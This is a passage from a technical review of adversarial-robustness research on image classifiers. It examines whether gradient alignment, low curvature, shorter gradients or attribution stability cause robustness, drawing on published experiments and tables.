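Image-aligned training made attributions more stable than ordinary training did on all four data sets, though only slightly on SVHN by the overlap measure. This is evidence that shaping the gradient's direction can help. But the training also kept the gradient close to a nearly fixed target throughout a neighbourhood around each data point, which directly limits how much the gradient can turn, so the experiment can't show whether alignment at the data points alone would have had the same effect. The table also doesn't report how closely each network's gradients resembled its images.

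Networks with more robust predictions did not always have more robust attributions. On SVHN, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from zero to 50% but reduced attribution overlap from 60% to 40%. On the flower pictures, the adversarially trained and image-aligned networks had almost equally stable attributions, but one was more than twice as accurate under attack as the other.

Singh and colleagues show that if the output changes by some amount, the scores of Integrated Gradients must change by at least that much in total, because the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. Steady scores therefore imply a steady output. This is compatible with the result above, because the overlap depends only on which pixels score highest. If every score halves, the total changes a great deal but the overlap stays at 100%.

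*FAR* (2020) raises two objections to using alignment with the input to achieve robustness. One is that alignment strictly bounds robustness only where the network is locally linear. The gradient is constant in such a region, so a result that holds only there can't explain why attributions change. The inequality above avoids this problem because it doesn't need linearity.

The other objection is that zero-valued pixels add nothing to the inner product of image and gradient, however large the gradient is there. This matters less for the cosine that Singh and colleagues use, because it also divides by the gradient's length, so a large gradient at those pixels lowers the cosine.

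### Adversarial training and steadier attributions

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, examined the effect of adversarial training on attributions more closely. On FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, they compared ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks that also blur the feature maps after the first convolutional or residual block. They measured the attributions' sparsity, stability and faithfulness, but not their alignment with the manifold.

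Adversarial training made attributions more stable under random noise that left the prediction unchanged. But it worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the attribution with the change in the class scores (lower is better). For the gradient, this measure rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on FashionMNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on Imagenette. Integrated Gradients showed the same pattern.

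Bhusal and colleagues conclude that attributions can fluctuate in robust networks even when the class scores hardly change. The measure may exaggerate this because it divides by the change in the scores. Adversarial training shrinks that change, so the ratio can rise even when the attribution has become steadier. Blurring the feature maps lowered the ratio on all three data sets, though only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. It changed accuracy under attack by less than 1.5 percentage points.

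Their theoretical analysis uses a one-layer model f(x) = h(w·x), whose gradient is h′(w·x)w. They prove that between two inputs x and x′ the gradient changes by at most

$$\sup|h''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

In this model, however, the gradient is always parallel to w. An attack can change its length, and its sign if h can fall as well as rise, but can't change how credit is divided among the pixels. This holds whatever the angle between w and the manifold. The gradient can turn away from a fixed line only in a model with at least two layers.

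Two separate studies together give indirect evidence of a possible link between manifold alignment and stability. Adversarial training raised manifold alignment on all four data sets where Bordt and colleagues compared it with ordinary training. It also reduced the average sensitivity of the gradient attribution in all six combinations of network and data set that Mehrpanah and colleagues tested. On STL10, another collection of photographs, sensitivity fell from 0.27 to 0.18 in a convolutional network and from 0.69 to 0.52 in a transformer. However, adversarial training could also produce each improvement separately.

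The effect of the high learning rate is harder to explain by alignment. It reduced the average turn in Mehrpanah and colleagues' ResNet50 to about 6°, compared with 12° for adversarial training. For alignment alone to limit the normal parts' contribution to 6°, the tangent ratio would have to be above 0.998, but the adversarially trained network on MNIST32 reached only 0.68. Unless the high learning rate produces far better alignment than that, the ResNet50's gradients probably have long normal parts that barely change from one input to the next.

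## Which property causes which?

Networks that resist attacks on their predictions tend to have low function curvature and gradients that look meaningful to people. The association also holds for the randomly smoothed networks of Kaur and colleagues, but weakens in the excessively robust networks of Srinivas and colleagues. Any of these properties could produce the others, or training could produce each separately.

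To test which property causes which, researchers impose one property and measure the rest. This works only if the intervention does not directly change the others, which is hard to arrange. The measured robustness must also be real, because some defences only hide useful gradients from the attacker (gradient masking) and fail against stronger attacks.

### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz and colleagues trained networks to have perceptually aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. Let f_y be the score for class y, and let g(x, y) be a target vector that should turn the image x into a member of class y. They added this penalty to the ordinary loss:

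$$\lambda\sum_y\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla f_y(x),\,g(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty depends only on the direction of each gradient, so the network can't reduce it by making the gradient shorter. They tried four kinds of target:

- One image: the vector from x to an arbitrary training image of class y.
- Class mean: the vector from x to the average training image of class y.
- Nearest neighbour: the vector from x to the closest image in a limited sample of class y.
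- Score-based: a diffusion model's score for class y minus its score without a label. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the gradient of log p(y | x) for images with a medium amount of noise.

They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) on clean images, under attacks of total length 0.5, and under attacks of 8/255 per pixel.

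| Training | ResNet, clean | ResNet, length | ResNet, pixel | ViT, clean | ViT, length | ViT, pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| One image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% | 78.1% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% | 79.0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% | 79.0% | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| Score-based | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
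| Adversarial, length limit | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial, pixel limit | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

Training the ResNet's gradients to point toward one arbitrary image per class raised its accuracy under the length-limited attack from zero to 47%. With score-based targets, the ResNet came close to adversarial training, and the transformer did much better than adversarial training under that attack. On STL10, which has only 5,000 training images, score-based targets gave 66% accuracy under attack and adversarial training gave about 46%. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the attack length on CIFAR-10 to 1, the score-based ResNet kept 30% accuracy, versus 19% for the network trained against attacks of length 0.5. The score-based ResNet was much weaker against large pixel-limited attacks, with only 2% accuracy at 16/255.

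A larger λ made the gradients look better and the networks more robust, although Ganz and colleagues judged the gradients by eye. Adding the penalty to adversarial training also raised accuracy under the length-limited attack from 60.8% to 61.7%.

The robustness therefore seems real, but the penalty may have changed more than alignment. If a network satisfied the class-mean penalty perfectly at every input, its score for class y wouldn't change in any direction perpendicular to the line towards the class mean. The score would then depend only on the distance from the mean, so its level sets would be spheres around the mean. At a distance of 10, a step of length 0.5 along such a sphere turns the gradient by less than 3°, so the penalty also favours flat level sets. The penalty applies only at the training images, but Ganz and colleagues report that the gradients stayed meaningful beyond them.

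Score-based targets raise a different problem because they are gradients of the best classifier for noisy images, and a classifier that works under substantial noise is probably hard to fool with small perturbations. Ganz and colleagues set aside earlier studies that copied gradients from adversarially trained networks because those studies already relied on robust training. A milder form of this objection applies to their own diffusion targets. It doesn't apply to the three simpler targets, but the transformer trained with those reached only about 14% to 15% accuracy under the length-limited attack.

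For photographs, the simpler targets also aren't tangent to the data manifold, because the straight line from one photograph to another passes through blends that don't look like real photographs. The image experiments therefore impose perceptual alignment, not manifold alignment.

Ganz and colleagues did impose manifold alignment in a small synthetic experiment. They placed six clusters of points, alternating between two classes, on the line x₂ = 2x₁ in the plane, so the vector to the nearest neighbour runs exactly along the line. An ordinary network and an aligned one both classified every test point correctly. Attacks of length 15, about a third of the distance between neighbouring clusters, reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.0% and the aligned network's to 75.5%. The ordinary network's decision boundary ran close to the line, as in the dimpled manifold model, while the aligned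 network's was much further away. This is good evidence that tangent gradients can protect predictions on a flat manifold, at least with a single normal direction.

*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also reports that attributions can improve robustness, and that finer attribution maps help more. But the method uses the maps to imitate adversarial perturbations during training, so it can't separate the effect of alignment from that of adversarial training.

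### Matching the class scores to the density of images

Ganz and colleagues' penalty acts on the gradients of the class scores. As noted earlier, adding the same function to every score changes these gradients but not the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, trace this to the softmax function, which converts the scores into probabilities:

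$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Adding $h(x)$ to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{h(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. The gradient of the loss doesn't change either. For class $i$ it is $-\nabla f_i+\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j$, and the added terms $-\nabla h+\sum_j p_j\nabla h$ sum to zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, let two classes have the scores x₁ and −x₁, with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Adding 100x₂ to both scores changes the gradients to (1, 100) and (−1, 100) but leaves the probabilities the same at every input. Any attack on the predictions therefore works equally well on the original and modified models. The models that Anders and colleagues constructed, by contrast, agree only on the data manifold.

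Only the differences between the classes' gradients affect the predictions, so the alignment of a single score's gradient can't guarantee robust predictions, and robust predictions can't guarantee that alignment. Ganz and colleagues' penalty also constrains these differences, because it sets a target for every class.

Since score gradients could be arbitrary, Srinivas and Fleuret ask why they have visible structure in ordinary networks. They treat the scores as a model of the images. If all classes are equally common, one can read $e^{f_i(x)}$ as the density of images in class i, up to a constant factor, so the gradient of the score is the gradient of the log-density. They hypothesize that gradients look structured when this implicit density is close to the true one.

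To test this, they used score matching, which makes ∇f_i resemble the gradient of the true log-density. The true density is unknown, but integration by parts turns the mean squared difference between the two gradients into an expression that doesn't contain it. Up to a constant, half the mean squared difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{tr}(H_i)+\tfrac12\|\nabla f_i\|^2\Big]$$

where H_i is the Hessian of f_i and tr(H_i), its trace, is the sum of its diagonal entries. A negative trace means that the score tends to fall when one adds a little noise to the image, as a density of real images should. The ordinary network instead gave noisy images higher scores than real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated the trace by comparing the scores of clean and noisy images. They also trained a network to have a high trace, which they call anti-score-matching.

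One experiment used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. To see what each network had learned about the classes, the researchers changed random inputs step by step to raise a class score, then had a separate classifier identify the resulting images.

| Training | Accuracy | Generated images identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
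| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradient ranked lowest with the image's mean value. Accuracy held up best with score matching and the gradient-norm penalty, and worst with anti-score-matching. This could be because some networks cope better with altered images, so they repeated the test using the ordinary network to evaluate all the altered images. The score-matched network's gradients identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. The score-matched network's gradients may therefore describe the images more than they describe the network being explained.

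Other properties changed along with density alignment. The score-matching objective contains the squared length of the gradient, and penalising that length alone produced more recognisable images than score matching did. Anti-score-matching is better evidence for the hypothesis because it acts on the trace directly, but raising the trace also adds function curvature. Srinivas and Fleuret didn't test robustness to attacks and only conjecture that score matching may have effects similar to adversarial training.

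### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of its loss. They then tested whether the lower curvature causes the robustness or is only a by-product.

Their theory treats the loss near an image as quadratic. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise to change the label, g the loss gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, assumed to be positive. A perturbation of length r raises the loss by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives a lower bound on the length of any successful perturbation:

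$$r\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

If ‖g‖ and c are both 1, the bound is close to 1 when ν is almost zero. It falls to 0.5 when ν is 4 and to 0.2 when ν is 40.

The penalty ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² is meant to lower the curvature of the loss ℓ. Here h is a step size and z is the direction in which a one-step attack would move the image x. On CIFAR-10, 20 epochs of fine-tuning with this penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under attacks of 8/255 per pixel from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. A wider network reached 41.4% under attack, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training.

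Gradient masking probably doesn't explain these results. Increasing the attack on the wider network from 20 steps to 100 lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients was less effective, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. However, these checks predate AutoAttack.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature causes the robustness. But their penalty, like the Hessian norm, also falls when the gradient gets shorter, even if its direction changes just as quickly.

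In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) separate the two effects by dividing the norm of the Hessian by the length of the gradient, a ratio they call normalised curvature. To keep it low, they use a softplus-like activation function, penalise the function's sharpness during training, and limit how much each layer can stretch its input. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with attacks limited by total length. "Curvature penalty" is the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

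| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | Attack of length 0.1 | Attack of length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature network with gradient-norm penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
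| Curvature penalty | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The second row comes closest to changing curvature alone. Normalised curvature fell by about three quarters and the gradient became slightly longer, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. The curvature penalty more than halved the gradient's length, and a penalty on that length alone worked about as well. Most of the robustness that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed to lower curvature may therefore have come from shorter gradients.

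Curvature matters more for longer perturbations, as expected from the νr² term in the bound. Combining the low-curvature design with the gradient-norm penalty added 0.8 points to the accuracy at length 0.05 and 4.6 points at length 0.2. Both lengths are short compared with an 8/255 change in every pixel, which has length 1.7. At that length, curvature could have a larger effect than the table shows.

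Lowering the normalised curvature did more to stabilise attributions. To a first approximation, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by at most the normalised curvature times ‖δ‖, as a fraction of the gradient's length. For a perturbation of length 0.01, this limit is 2.7 for the ordinary network and 0.25 for the low-curvature network with the gradient-norm penalty. Under random noise, the gradients of low-curvature networks were about ten times as stable as those of ordinary networks. This test did not use perturbations designed to change the attribution.

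Reducing curvature may also improve perceptual alignment. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that adversarial examples for their network, fine-tuned with a curvature penalty, resembled the class it wrongly predicted, as they do for adversarially trained networks. The penalty can also shorten gradients, so the resemblance could be due to gradient length instead.

Certified bounds don't depend on the strength of the attacks used in testing, because a certified radius holds against every attack up to that length. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses bounds on curvature to calculate such radii and proposes penalising the bound during training. But in the easiest version to compute, no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the method limits the network's slope as well as its curvature.

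Other studies change or monitor curvature during adversarial training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which a network keeps becoming more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. This shows that curvature affects how well adversarial training generalises, but not that low curvature would make a network robust without adversarial training.

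*SORA* (2026) discusses GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the loss gradient at an image similar in direction to the gradient at a noisy copy. Despite its name, it compares gradients with each other, not with the manifold, so it is closer to a curvature penalty. The paper uses a related measure only to predict when fast adversarial training is about to lose its robustness, and a measure can predict this without reflecting the cause. A high learning rate, which Mehrpanah and colleagues found to stabilise attributions, doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because it affects the whole course of training.

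### Shortening the gradient

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, varied the strength of a gradient-norm penalty and measured both robustness and alignment. By alignment they mean how closely the gradient matches the image itself:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x that predicts the sign of f, the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, which equals α(x). In the earlier example with data on a line through the origin, the input (0.8, 0.6) is a unit tangent vector, so α also equals the tangent ratio. In this case robustness and alignment are the same quantity, so neither can cause the other.

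A constant term breaks this identity. For example, the classifier x₂ − 0.5 has an alignment of zero at (3, 0), although the boundary is 0.5 away. A version of the identity still holds for ReLU networks without biases, because doubling their input doubles every score, so f(x) = x·∇f(x). With several classes, f has to be the difference between two class scores. The identity gives the distance to the boundary only if the network is roughly linear between the input and the boundary.

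Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned ResNet50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths. On ImageNet, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose with robustness at first and then levelled off. They measured robustness with three attacks, including the strong Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. All three gave the same overall pattern.

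Within a single network, however, more robust images were better aligned only on MNIST. ImageNet showed no visible correlation, although the best-aligned images should have been the hardest to attack if alignment with the image protected predictions directly. The median of x·∇f/‖∇f‖ was also close to zero on ImageNet, so for about half the images the gradient pointed away from the image. The rise in median alignment means only that these values became more spread out in both directions.

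Etmann and colleagues suggest that linearity links alignment and robustness. They derived an upper bound on robustness that consists of an alignment term and a term from the biases. As the ImageNet networks became more robust, the alignment term's share of the bound rose from below 55% to almost 85%. They conjecture that the penalty used to make the networks robust also made them more linear, which brought them closer to the case where alignment and robustness coincide. They used only this method, so other methods could give different results.

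A more recent intervention limits the gradient's length through the network's design. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) studies networks whose output can't change by more than the length of the change in the input. They were designed to be robust, but their gradients also matched the parts of an image that people attend to, without any training on human attention. This suggests that making a network robust can produce alignment. But these networks also use a loss based on optimal transport, and the theoretical explanation for the direction of their gradients relies on that loss, so the limit on length may not produce the alignment by itself.

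Robustness and alignment can also have different consequences. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, a regression on measured alignment predicted how much private information an attacker could recover from a network, but much less accurately than a regression on robustness. The alignment regression had a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit, where 0 means no predictive value) of 0.244 on the data used for fitting and 0.085 on the test set. If robust networks leaked more only because their gradients were aligned, alignment should have predicted the leakage at least as well as robustness did. However, alignment may have done worse simply because it is harder to measure.

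*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes that high-dimensional perceptual manifolds cause fragility, but no comparable intervention supports this. The paper's tests compare networks that already differ in robustness and don't change the dimension separately.

### Training for stable attributions

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trains for attribution robustness on MNIST. The method perturbs each image to change its gradient attribution and penalises the difference between the attributions before and after. A stronger penalty made the attributions considerably more stable and had little effect on accuracy. The attributions of unperturbed images also became clearer, although the penalty measures only stability. Clear gradients may therefore be a result of stability and not its cause. But if the gradient barely changes near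 the training images, the function also has low curvature there, so this intervention can't separate the effects of attribution stability from those of curvature.
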